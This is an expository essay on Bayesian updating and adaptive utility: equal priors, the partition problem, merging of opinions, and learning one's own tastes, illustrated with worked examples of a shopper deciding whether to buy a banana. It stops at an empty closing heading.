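# Bayesian updating over a complete set of hypotheses when the objective itself is revised during choice

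## What standard Bayesian decision theory assumes

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical model of reasoning and choice under uncertainty. It represents an agent by a probability for each hypothesis, which measures how strongly she believes it, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much she wants it. Evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the model goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. It took its modern form in the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who independently insisted that probability here means a person's degree of belief. Psychologists use the model to describe how people think, but its original use is normative, as a standard for how a rational agent should think and choose. Fixed utilities can cause problems for the normative use because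 an agent may be unsure what she wants.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a woman choosing between an apple and a banana for her lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she cannot taste it before she buys it. Suppose, as an addition to Houlding's example, that she also cannot tell whether the banana is ripe. The standard theory fully covers her uncertainty about ripeness, but it is much less clear how she should handle her uncertainty about her own taste.

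### Beliefs and evidence

A hypothesis is a statement about the world that an agent holds provisionally and will revise if the evidence goes against it. A set of hypotheses is complete if exactly one of them must be true. "The banana is ripe" and "the banana is not ripe" form a complete set, but "the banana is ripe" and "she likes bananas" do not, because both or neither could be true. To cover both questions, the shopper needs four hypotheses, one for each combination of ripe or unripe with liking or not liking bananas.

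Each hypothesis has a probability between 0 and 1, and over a complete set the probabilities add up to 1. The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E arrives. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of H given the evidence. For a complete set H₁, …, Hₙ, Bayes' rule connects them:

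P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

where

P(E) = P(H₁) · P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) · P(E | Hₙ).

The formula for P(E) is the law of total probability, and it is correct only if the set of hypotheses is complete. An agent conditionalises on E when she adopts the posterior as her new probability.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a disease that affects 2.5 per cent of people and a blood test whose false positive and false negative rates are both 5 per cent. A positive result has a total probability of 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725. The posterior probability of disease is then 0.025 × 0.95 / 0.0725, or about 0.33. A patient who tests positive is probably healthy, even though the test is fairly accurate, because the prior was so low.

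One popular argument for conditionalising is that if someone revises her beliefs by any other rule, an opponent can offer her a series of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Critics question whether exposure to a sure loss is always a sign of irrationality, but most Bayesians accept conditionalising.

### Utility and choice

A utility function, u, gives each outcome a number, and the number is higher for outcomes that the agent wants more. It need not measure happiness: someone may rank an outcome higher because it is fair, although it will leave her less happy. The utility function is the agent's objective, the function whose value she tries to make as large as possible. Under uncertainty she weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. If an act a leads to outcome oᵢ when hypothesis Hᵢ is true, its expected utility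 is

EU(a) = P(H₁) · u(o₁) + … + P(Hₙ) · u(oₙ)

and she should choose an act for which this sum is highest. (Where the act itself makes some outcomes likelier, the weights are probabilities given the act.) For the shopper the comparison is between

EU(banana) = P(ripe) · u(ripe banana) + P(unripe) · u(unripe banana)

and EU(apple) = u(apple). Her doubt about ripeness is there in the formula, as the two probabilities. Her doubt about whether she likes bananas is not. She needs a number for u(ripe banana) before she can do the sum, and nothing she has eaten so far supplies one.

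If she smells the banana and decides it is probably ripe, she may switch from the apple to the banana without changing her objective. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, marks this difference between choice and objective with the term "intrinsic utility function", which covers only the combinations of things an agent ultimately cares about. How much she wants anything else also depends on her beliefs, so it changes with the evidence.

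### What the classical theorems take for granted

Decision theorists derive utilities from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this in their 1944 book on game theory, which, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, rediscovered a simpler version of an idea of Ramsey's. In the HET Website's account, they began with a preference relation over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities), derived a utility function from it, and then proved that this function has the expected-utility form. According to EconPort, if all the preference axioms hold, a utility function exists, and the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes.

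The version Houlding sets out has four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. The Archimedean axiom, a continuity condition, means that if she finds A better than B and B better than C, she finds some mixture of A and C better than B and some other mixture worse. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference between them. Most of the dispute about expected utility has been over independence, but the banana example concerns completeness.

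A utility scale needs two fixed points, so we give the best reward the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The utility of any other reward is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that reward for certain and a gamble that pays the best reward with probability p and the worst otherwise. The values 1 and 0 are a convention. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does every function v = c · u + d with c greater than 0, because each expected utility EU becomes c · EU + d and the ranking of acts stays the same. In mathematical terms, u is unique only up to a positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in their zero and in the size of a degree. If the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on one such scale, it is twice as large on all of them, but "A is worth twice as much as B" may be true on one scale and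 false on another. An arbitrary scale does no harm when there is a single utility function, but it matters a great deal once an agent has to average over several.

The indifference test also shows how much self-knowledge the theory assumes. The shopper would have to say what chance of getting her favourite food, with her least favourite as the alternative, is exactly as good to her as a ripe banana, and she has little basis for an answer. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) offers a way to avoid introspection. He holds that decisions between acts should settle what a person prefers, so the shopper prefers one fruit if she would take it over the other. But her decision then depends on both her taste and her guess about it, and the first bite may prove the guess wrong. Houlding objects that classical theory cannot account for this because it assumes that the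 utility she obtains is the one her function indicated.

Houlding also cites test drives and free samples as everyday evidence that people learn their preferences. These examples are weaker than they look, since someone with settled tastes would still want a test drive to learn how the car handles. The banana is a better example, because a shopper could have a complete description of the fruit, including its ripeness, and still be unsure whether she would enjoy it.

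A defender of the standard theory can reply using Savage's framework. Savage described a decision by three lists: the possible states of the world, the acts open to the person, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage says there are four states, one for each combination of good or rotten with spoils or does not spoil. He thinks this solution works quite generally. The shopper can likewise list "I like bananas" among the states and redescribe the consequences as "a banana that I enjoy" and "a banana that I do not enjoy". This fits Savage's idea of a consequence, which includes anything that may happen to the person.

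For plain questions of taste the reply seems right, but it assumes that the shopper already knows how much she wants "a banana that I enjoy" compared with an apple or a cheaper lunch. If she is unsure how much enjoyment should count against money or health, describing the lunches in more detail will not help her. She could include the answer to that question in the description of the state, but then the right utility function depends on the state, so the same outcome has different utilities in different states.

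Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that a prize's value does not depend on which event yields it. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann extended the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern to gambles without known probabilities, using horse races as their model. If two bets on a race differ only in what they pay when one particular horse wins, their monotonicity axiom requires the agent's preference between the bets to follow her preference between those two payments. A prize is therefore worth the same whichever horse wins. Houlding illustrates what the axiom rules out with a racing fan who values £100 won on Red Rum more than £100 won on Desert Orchid. Savage's third postulate has much the same effect in his own system. Theorists usually deal with such a fan by redescribing the prize to include the horse.

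Savage's treatment of time also builds in the assumption that preferences are constant. In his theory a person makes one decision, now, about a whole plan. If the rotten egg ruins the omelet, the cook does not face a new choice about breakfast, because "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" was already one of the acts on the list. The cook's preferences at the moment of planning rank every branch of the plan, and later preferences play no part. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan an entire life this way, but only because the task is far beyond human ability, and he recommended the method for problems small enough to survey. The standard theory also has no rule for revising utilities that would match conditionalising for beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as an open question whether there should be any constraints on how basic desires change over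 time.

### An objective discovered, changed or steered

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the demands that classical rationality makes on an agent, including that she attach definite pay-offs to all outcomes and rank them completely. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. Near the end he wrote that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Houlding cites the sentence as an example of uncertain preference, and this part of it is one, because the organism is learning about a pay-off function it already has. But in the first half of the same sentence, Simon wrote that the consequences an organism experiences "may change the pay-off function". Eating cheese would then alter how much the organism likes it rather than reveal a settled liking. Simon mentioned these as complications and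 did not try to formalise them.

Suppose the shopper buys apples all through one month and bananas all through the next. She may have liked bananas from the start without knowing it until a friend gave her a slice. In that case she discovered her objective, and only her beliefs about it changed. By her own standard, the month of apples was a mistake, though an excusable one. Houlding's theory of adaptive utility, in which an agent averages over the utility functions that might be hers, covers only this kind of discovery. The agent's true preferences are fixed in advance, as facts she can learn about but not choose.

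Her taste may instead have changed. She would have disliked bananas in the first month but likes them in the second, perhaps only because time passed. In that case, choosing apples was not a mistake, and a slice of banana in the first month would have given her correct information that later went out of date. If she enjoys the fourth banana in a week less than the first, however, a single unchanging utility function over whole weeks of lunches can still describe her. Her objective has changed only if she would rank the same complete sequences of lunches differently at different times.

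Her own choices may also have shaped her objective. People acquire tastes by eating things, so a month of eating bananas may produce the liking that later justifies it. Or she may let a friend decide what she likes, and pick a friend who is sure to recommend the cheaper fruit. In both cases, her choice partly determines the standard by which she will judge later lunches. That gives her a reason to prefer some standards to others, and it may be a bad reason, such as that a standard is easy to satisfy. An agent whose tastes are fixed but unknown can't influence the standard this way, because nothing she does at the shop affects which hypothesis about her tastes is true.

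## Updating a complete set of hypotheses from equal priors

Suppose for now that the shopper knows her own tastes and only wants to find out whether the banana is ripe. She has no idea, so she gives every hypothesis in a complete set the same probability. With n hypotheses, this uniform prior is 1/n for each. In Bayes' rule the factor 1/n then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

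P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ)]

Her posterior for a hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods. The likelihoods need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same evidence under different hypotheses. Suppose her three hypotheses are that the banana is green, ripe or overripe, and she finds that it is soft. If the probability of softness is 0.1 for a green banana, 0.6 for a ripe one and 0.9 for an overripe one, the sum is 1.6 and the posteriors are 0.0625, 0.375 and 0.5625.

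Next she smells it. A sweet smell has probability 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 under the three hypotheses, and we assume that smell and softness are independent given ripeness. She uses her posteriors from the pressing as priors, multiplies each by the new likelihood, divides by the total, and gets about 0.012, 0.565 and 0.424. If she had updated once on both observations, she would have multiplied the likelihoods to get 0.01, 0.48 and 0.36. Dividing these by their sum, 0.85, gives the same posteriors. This works because P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H and E₁). It fails if she returns to equal priors before the second observation, which discards the first, or if she counts the same fact twice, for example by treating a friend's remark that the banana is soft as new evidence.

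The order of updates can also matter if the agent learns nothing for certain. *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew 2010) gives the example of a figure in the distance who is Paul (a blond man), Jeff (a black-haired man) or Taj (a black-haired woman), with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. One glimpse moves the probability that the figure is male to 1/2, and another moves the probability of black hair to 3/4. Under the updating rule Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend for such cases, Paul ends up with probability 1/4 if the glimpse of the figure's sex comes first and 5/48 if the glimpse of the hair comes first. They don't regard this as a flaw, since the same shift from a different starting point need not come from the same experience. Everything below assumes that the agent learns her evidence with certainty.

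It is often easier to compare two hypotheses at a time, using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(Hᵢ | E) / P(Hⱼ | E) = [P(Hᵢ) / P(Hⱼ)] × [P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E | Hⱼ)]

When two hypotheses have equal priors, their posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The other hypotheses in the set do not affect these odds. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the odds between them do not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of conditionalising.

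The odds form also shows how a uniform prior can mislead. In the earlier blood test example, a positive result is 19 times as likely with the disease as without it, so prior odds of 1 to 39 become posterior odds of 19 to 39, a probability of 0.33, as before. Equal priors would give 0.95, but they are unjustified here because the doctor knows how common the disease is.

### Chamberlin's reason for holding several hypotheses

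Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis in the set, so an investigator who has only one theory cannot use it. In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin gave a different reason for wanting several. He argued that a scientist who thinks of an explanation becomes fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and then notices the facts that fit and neglects the ones that do not. A premature explanation then turns into what Chamberlin called a ruling theory. A single working hypothesis is meant only to guide the search for facts, but he thought it could easily become a ruling theory too. His remedy was to develop every tenable explanation together, so that the investigator would not favour any one of them.

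Chamberlin's hypotheses do not form a complete set in the Bayesian sense. His main example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Some geologists attributed them to old river valleys with blocked outlets, others to excavation by ice, and others to a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed and that the real problem was to find out how much. A complete set would have to include the possible combinations of causes. Three causes that may each have operated or not give eight hypotheses, or seven if at least one must have operated. Specifying how much each cause contributed would add more.

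Chamberlin also recommended equal attention, which is different from equal probability. A geologist can work as hard on a theory she gives one chance in ten as on a more likely one. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects his method with a modern dispute in statistics over whether to test a single null hypothesis or compare several models. But the method doesn't specify what probabilities the rival hypotheses should start with.

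### The case for equal priors

The oldest rule for setting priors is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. If an agent's evidence supports neither of two propositions more than the other, she should give them equal probability. If all we know about a die is that it looks symmetric, for example, we should give each face a probability of 1/6. One way to derive the principle is to assume that if the agent is ignorant, swapping the labels on the hypotheses should not change her probabilities. Only a uniform distribution stays the same under every swap.

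Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest requires equal probabilities only when there is no evidence. A stronger version also requires them when the evidence treats all the basic possibilities symmetrically. The strongest requires them whenever the evidence permits them. If the shopper knows only that the chance of ripeness lies between 0.4 and 0.9, her evidence is not symmetric, but it permits a probability of 1/2. The strongest version therefore requires her to assign 1/2.

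The principle of maximum entropy extends the idea to cases where the evidence rules out equal probabilities. The entropy of a distribution is

−[P(H₁) log P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) log P(Hₙ)]

and it is highest when the distribution is uniform. Edwin Jaynes proposed that an agent should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit her evidence. If the shopper knows that the probability of ripe is 0.6, she should split the remaining 0.4 evenly between green and overripe.

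Williamson offers a practical reason for equal priors. He supposes that the agent does not yet know what choices she will face, and he puts four conditions on the loss she should anticipate from her beliefs. Full belief in a truth incurs no loss, the loss grows as her belief in the truth falls, the loss on a proposition depends only on her belief in that proposition, and losses on independent subjects add up. These conditions make the loss proportional to −log of the probability she gave to what turns out true. If she gives ripeness a probability of 0.9 and the chance of ripeness could be anything, the worst case is that the banana is certain to be unripe, and her loss (in natural logarithms) is 2.30. If she gives ripeness 1/2, her loss is 0.69 whatever happens, and no other probability has a better worst case. The argument should persuade a cautious agent, but someone who doesn't mind a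 bad worst case has no reason to accept it.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue from accuracy instead. They assume that the agent considers finitely many possible worlds and that she ought to make her beliefs as accurate as she can. They measure the inaccuracy of a degree of belief x by the square of its distance from the truth value, so it is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. In a companion paper they argue that other measures lead the agent into dilemmas. From these premises they derive both the probability axioms and conditionalising, by having the agent minimise the inaccuracy she expects by her own lights. A first prior needs something more, because an agent with no probabilities yet cannot calculate an expectation. For this they add a premise called Minimize, on which the agent should choose the degree of belief with the smallest total inaccuracy, summed over all the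 worlds her evidence leaves open. If a proposition is true in k of n worlds, the total is

k(1 − x)² + (n − k)x²

which is smallest at x = k/n. Each single world therefore gets 1/n.

The weak point is the unweighted sum. Adding up inaccuracy with every world counting once looks very much like taking an expectation with equal probabilities. Leitgeb and Pettigrew deny that it is one, since the agent has no belief function at that stage, but they concede that the premise may beg the question and that the conclusion follows "a bit too easily". They put it forward much more tentatively than their other results. Williamson has a more general objection to arguments of this kind. If beliefs are epistemically rational whenever they fit the evidence, accuracy can't require the agent to pick the uniform distribution rather than another that fits. He thinks only practical reasons can do that.

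Leitgeb and Pettigrew also allow that someone may want a non-uniform prior to learn from experience. Suppose a shopper takes three bananas from one box, each ripe or not, so that there are eight possible sequences. If each sequence has probability 1/8, then after two ripe bananas the third is still ripe with probability 1/2, so she learns nothing about it from the first two. If her prior is instead uniform over the number of ripe bananas (none, one, two or three), with each quarter divided evenly among the sequences with that number, then after two ripe bananas the third is ripe with probability 3/4.

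### Dividing the set differently

Equal priors can give the same banana different probabilities of being ripe, depending on how a shopper divides the possibilities. If her set is "ripe or not ripe", ripe gets a probability of 1/2. If it is "ripe, green or overripe", ripe gets 1/3. Both sets are complete, and neither the fruit nor her evidence has changed. If she would buy the banana only at a probability of ripeness above 0.4, she buys it only when she uses the first set. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, retells an example from Keynes with the same structure. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, so equal priors give France 1/3. If Ireland and Great Britain are combined as the British Isles, France gets 1/2.

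Evidence can make the difference small. Suppose the shopper makes four observations that are independent given the banana's true state, and each is three times as likely if the banana is ripe as under any alternative. The likelihood ratio for all four is 3⁴ = 81. The posterior for ripe is then 81/(81 + 1) = 81/82 with two hypotheses and 81/(81 + 1 + 1) = 81/83 with three.

| Observations | "Ripe or unripe" | "Ripe, green or overripe" | Gap |
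|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (0.500) | 1/3 (0.333) | 0.167 |
| 1 | 3/4 (0.750) | 3/5 (0.600) | 0.150 |
| 2 | 9/10 (0.900) | 9/11 (0.818) | 0.082 |
| 3 | 27/28 (0.964) | 27/29 (0.931) | 0.033 |
| 4 | 81/82 (0.988) | 81/83 (0.976) | 0.012 |

A gap of 0.012 is negligible for most purchases. However, the odds against ripeness are 1 to 81 with two hypotheses and 2 to 81 with three, and they will differ by a factor of two however many observations follow. This matters when an unlikely outcome would cause a large loss, for example if an unripe banana would make the shopper seriously ill.

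The example is also simpler than most because its observations are equally likely for green and overripe bananas. Softness, by contrast, has a probability of 0.1 for a green banana and 0.9 for an overripe one, so its probability for an "unripe" banana is between the two and depends on the chance that the banana is green. A shopper who works with only two hypotheses still has to estimate that chance before she can update on softness.

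### When different priors converge

Two people with different priors will come to agree only if neither gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero and the hypotheses predict different evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. After the four observations above, the odds between green and overripe are still 1 to 1, and a friend who began by thinking green three times as likely as overripe will still think so. The calculation also assumes that the two people assign the same likelihoods and that their set includes the true hypothesis.

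Even then it may take a long time. If someone begins with odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis, 13 observations, each favoring it by a likelihood ratio of 3, bring her past even odds. With a likelihood ratio of 1.01, she needs nearly 1,400 such observations.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in 1982, proved general theorems about the merging of opinions. Under suitable starting conditions, two coherent agents must be certain that their probabilities will merge as their shared evidence grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several worries about these theorems. The agents' certainty that they will merge does not guarantee that they do, and merging may take too long to be useful. The proofs also need countable additivity, which extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many exclusive propositions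 and which some Bayesians reject. Convergence is therefore a good reason not to worry about the choice of set when evidence is plentiful and discriminating, but it is not much help to the shopper, who has to choose her lunch today.

### Replies to the partition problem

One reply is that only one way of dividing the possibilities is right. Williamson applies the principle of indifference to the most fine-grained set of exclusive propositions that the agent can express. If the shopper can distinguish green from overripe, ripe gets 1/3. This rule gives a single answer, but it makes her probability depend on her vocabulary. Once she learns to divide overripe bananas into spotted and black, ripe drops to 1/4, although she has learned nothing about this banana. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that dependence on language is a problem for any account of how to draw conclusions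 from evidence. If he is right, dropping the principle of indifference would not solve the problem.

Equal priors over the finest set can also conflict with known chances. Suppose each banana in a box has a known 0.9 chance of being ripe, independently of the others. The probability that three bananas are all ripe is then 0.729, and the probability that all three are unripe is 0.001, but equal priors over the sequences make these two outcomes equally likely. Gallow (2022) argues in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* that if actual frequencies can depart from chances, nobody who recognises such possibilities can both spread her credence evenly over them and match her credences to the chances.

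Roger White defends the principle more cautiously. It gives conflicting answers only if we judge the evidence to be symmetric over both sets, and he argues that at least one of those judgements must be wrong. That would save the principle, but a shopper who wants a number would still have to know which judgement to give up. Norton finds it far-fetched that some feature of one description should entitle us to be indifferent over that description alone. He adds that even if there were such a feature, the problem would return for anyone who didn't know about it. In *How to be indifferent*, Sebastian Liu replies that the problem is a special case of a wider dispute over whether a body of evidence always fixes a single rational set of credences. He offers one solution for those who think it does and another for those who think it doesn't.

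Harold Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for symmetries in the problem itself. Suppose we know only that a square has sides between 1 and 4 centimetres. If equal intervals of length are equally probable, the probability that a side is between 1 and 2 centimetres is 1/3, but if equal intervals of area are equally probable, it is 3/15, or 1/5. Their approach uses a density proportional to 1/length, which gives 1/2. The answer is the same whether we start from length or area, since 2 is halfway from 1 to 4 by multiplication and 4 is halfway from 1 to 16.

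But a very ignorant agent has more symmetries than any probability distribution can respect. Norton considers a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing x by 1 − x gives an equivalent description, and so does replacing it by 1 − √(2x − x²), because each replacement undoes itself when repeated. Both reverse the order of the values. If the probabilities must stay the same under each, the probability that x is below 1/2 must equal both the probability that it is above 1/2 and the probability that it is above about 0.134. The values between 0.134 and 1/2 must then have zero probability. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives zero probability everywhere, so no distribution respects both symmetries. Jaynes himself admitted in 1973 that some problems are overdetermined in this way, and that he did not know how to tell in general whether a problem was well posed.

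Norton concludes that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. He would give "ripe", "green" and "unripe" the same ignorance value, which does not add up as probabilities do. This removes the contradiction but leaves the shopper without the probabilities she needs to calculate expected utilities. Other philosophers represent ignorance by a range of probabilities. But if the range includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1, four observations with a combined likelihood ratio of 81 leave the range unchanged, because multiplying the set of all positive odds by 81 gives the same set.

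Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti and Savage avoid the problem by not requiring equal priors. On their view any coherent prior is permissible, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. The shopper can use 1/2, 1/3 or 0.7, depending on what she believes. But coherence also permits priors with which she would never generalise from experience, however many ripe bananas come out of the box. In *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, Suppes (2007) complains that the founders of the subjective view paid almost no attention to the experience from which people form their priors. Coherence does not explain why we expect an experienced physicist to have a better prior about a physics experiment than a distinguished professor of English literature.

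Suppes's point is probably the most useful one for ripeness. A shopper who has watched what the shop sells doesn't need to choose between 1/2 and 1/3, because she can start from the proportion of ripe bananas she has seen there. But she has no such record of her own reactions to bananas, because she has never eaten one.

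## Adding the objective to the hypotheses

In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that someone who does not know her own tastes should treat them like any other unknown. She lists the utility functions that might be hers, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, contrast this with the usual theory, in which new information can change an agent's probabilities but not her utilities. Their proposal keeps most of that theory. The agent still maximises expected utility, but her list of hypotheses is longer because each one must describe her tastes as well as the world.

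### The state of mind

Houlding calls the unknown parameter θ the agent's state of mind. Each value of θ picks out one candidate objective, written u(·|θ), which is her utility function if that value is the true one. Her adaptive utility is the average of the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities:

au(·) = E[u(·|θ)] = P(θ₁) · u(·|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ) · u(·|θₙ)

Suppose a ripe banana is worth 10 to the shopper if she likes bananas and 2 if she does not, and she thinks the two equally likely. Its adaptive utility is then the average, 6. If she becomes surer that she likes bananas, the average rises, but the 10 and the 2 do not change. We assume for now that both numbers are on a common scale, although the computer scientist Craig Boutilier found that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how one represents each candidate. The average also does not show how unsure she is,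 since a lunch she is certain is worth 6 has the same adaptive utility. In *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, Houlding and Coolen (2011) use the term trial aversion for a reluctance to choose options whose utility is very uncertain.

This definition also helps with the indifference test, in which the shopper could not name the probability p that would make the gamble as good to her as a ripe banana. If the best and worst prizes have utilities of 10 and 0, she can now say that p is either 1 or 0.2 and that she thinks the two values are equally likely. Houlding likens this to a hierarchical prior, which is a probability distribution over an unknown probability.

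Houlding takes θ to be fixed and outside the agent's control. It affects only how much a fruit is worth to her, not which fruit she gets.

A person's taste can still be correlated with the state of the world. Houlding imagines a woman choosing between a shop that sells only chocolate cake and another that sells carrot cake on some days and sponge cake on others. If the owner of the second shop picks the day's cake at random, her taste is unrelated to which cake is on sale. If he is good at guessing what that day's customers want, the more likely she thinks she is to prefer carrot cake, the more she should expect to find it on sale.

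Houlding justifies averaging the candidates, rather than acting on the most probable one, with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and two from Anscombe and Aumann, monotonicity and reversal. Reversal means that if a prize depends on both a horse race and a roulette wheel, it makes no difference which comes first. He argues that if an agent accepts all six axioms, then for any given probabilities over θ, her adaptive utility is the only utility function that represents her preferences between acts, up to the choice of zero and unit. His proof treats buying a banana as a gamble whose prizes are utility values, then applies Anscombe and Aumann's theorem a second time, to gambles with prizes of that kind.

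To accept this second step, the shopper must have preferences between gambles that nobody could ever run. One such gamble gives her a ripe banana and a liking for bananas if a coin lands heads, and an unripe banana and a dislike of them if it lands tails. Houlding admits that this makes her utilities harder to find, but replies that the completeness axiom already required hypothetical choices. That is true, but the shopper's trouble began with completeness. Adaptive utility lets her choose without knowing which taste she has, but still requires her to compare outcomes across tastes.

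### One taste and four hypotheses

Suppose the shop now offers a free taste of the banana. The shopper gives each of her four joint hypotheses about ripeness and liking a prior of 1/4, so ripeness and liking are independent, each with probability 1/2. The apple is worth 5 to her under every hypothesis. For each hypothesis, the table gives the utility of the banana, the probability of a pleasant taste, and the posteriors.

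| Hypothesis | Prior | Utility of banana | P(pleasant) | After a pleasant taste | After an unpleasant taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, likes | 0.25 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.04 |
| Unripe, likes | 0.25 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.28 |
| Ripe, dislikes | 0.25 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.32 |
| Unripe, dislikes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.36 |

Before the taste, the expected utility of the banana is (10 + 4 + 2 + 0)/4 = 4, so she should buy the apple. The likelihoods of a pleasant taste add up to 1.5, which gives the posteriors in the table. After a pleasant taste the banana is worth

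0.600 × 10 + 0.200 × 4 + 0.133 × 2 + 0.067 × 0 = 7.07

and she should switch to it. After an unpleasant taste it is worth 0.04 × 10 + 0.28 × 4 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.36 × 0 = 2.16, and she should stay with the apple.

The pleasant taste raises the probability that the banana is ripe from 0.5 to 0.733 and the probability that she likes bananas from 0.5 to 0.8. This observation changes her beliefs about the fruit and about her objective, because the chance of a pleasant taste depends on both.

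It also makes the two questions depend on each other. At first, learning whether the banana was ripe would have taught her nothing about her taste. But an unpleasant taste has two obvious explanations, a bad banana and a dislike of bananas, and it lowers the probability that she likes bananas to 0.32. If the shopkeeper then admits that the banana was unripe, the probability rises to 0.28/0.64, or about 0.44. If he convinces her that it was ripe, the probability falls to 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. After a pleasant taste the dependence is much weaker. The probability that she likes bananas is then 0.75 if the banana was unripe and 0.82 if it was ripe. Her beliefs started out independent, but would have stayed so only if each likelihood were the product of one factor for ripeness and another for liking.

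The shopkeeper's remark can change what she buys the next day. Suppose he then has a banana that she can see is ripe. Based on the unpleasant taste alone, she values it at 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 2 = 4.56, which is less than the apple. Learning that the first banana was unripe changes her estimate of what she wants, even though she will not eat that banana. She now values the new one at 0.4375 × 10 + 0.5625 × 2 = 5.5, which is more than the apple.

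Because of the dependence, she can't calculate the adaptive utility of each kind of banana and then average over ripeness. After the unpleasant taste, the adaptive utilities are 4.56 for a ripe banana and 1.28 for an unripe one, and the probability of ripeness is 0.36. Their weighted average is 2.46, but the correct value is 2.16. The average is too high because it leaves out that she is unlikely to like bananas if the one that tasted unpleasant was ripe. Houlding's proof assumes that θ and the state of the world are independent. When they are not, she has to keep a probability for every joint hypothesis and sum over all of them.

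### The average of her later estimates

Before the taste, the shopper can work out how her estimate might change. The probability of a pleasant taste is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.375. Her estimate for the banana will therefore be 7.07 with probability 0.375 and 2.16 with probability 0.625, and

0.375 × 7.07 + 0.625 × 2.16 = 4

which is the estimate she already has. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let uᵢ be the utility of the banana if Hᵢ is true, and let E be a pleasant taste. The contribution of Hᵢ to the average of the later estimates is

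P(E) · P(Hᵢ | E) · uᵢ + P(not E) · P(Hᵢ | not E) · uᵢ

By Bayes' rule, P(E) · P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ), and the same holds for not E. The contribution is therefore

P(Hᵢ) · [P(E | Hᵢ) + P(not E | Hᵢ)] · uᵢ = P(Hᵢ) · uᵢ

because the two probabilities in the brackets add up to 1. Adding the contributions of all the hypotheses gives the present estimate. For "ripe, likes", for example, the two terms are 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.25 × 10.

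So she cannot consistently value the banana at 4 and expect to value it more highly, on average, once she has tried it. If she expects that, she should raise her estimate now. Houlding connects this with the statistician Michael Goldstein's argument that an agent exposes herself to a sure loss if she states one probability now but expects, on average, to hold a different one at a definite later time.

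The derivation assumes that she will conditionalise and that the uᵢ are the same before and after the taste. If she expects the first few bites to create a liking, she can consistently expect her estimate to rise, but then she expects her objective to change, not just her beliefs about it.

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, builds a counterpart of the property into a theory of choice. His agent picks something to consume today and, at the same time, a menu to choose from tomorrow. If the menu has only one item, its value to her today does not depend on what she consumes first. For example, someone committed to taking the bus tomorrow should value that ride the same whether she takes the bus or an Uber today. The property does not extend to menus with several items, which is why trying an item today can be valuable.

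### Where the likelihoods come from

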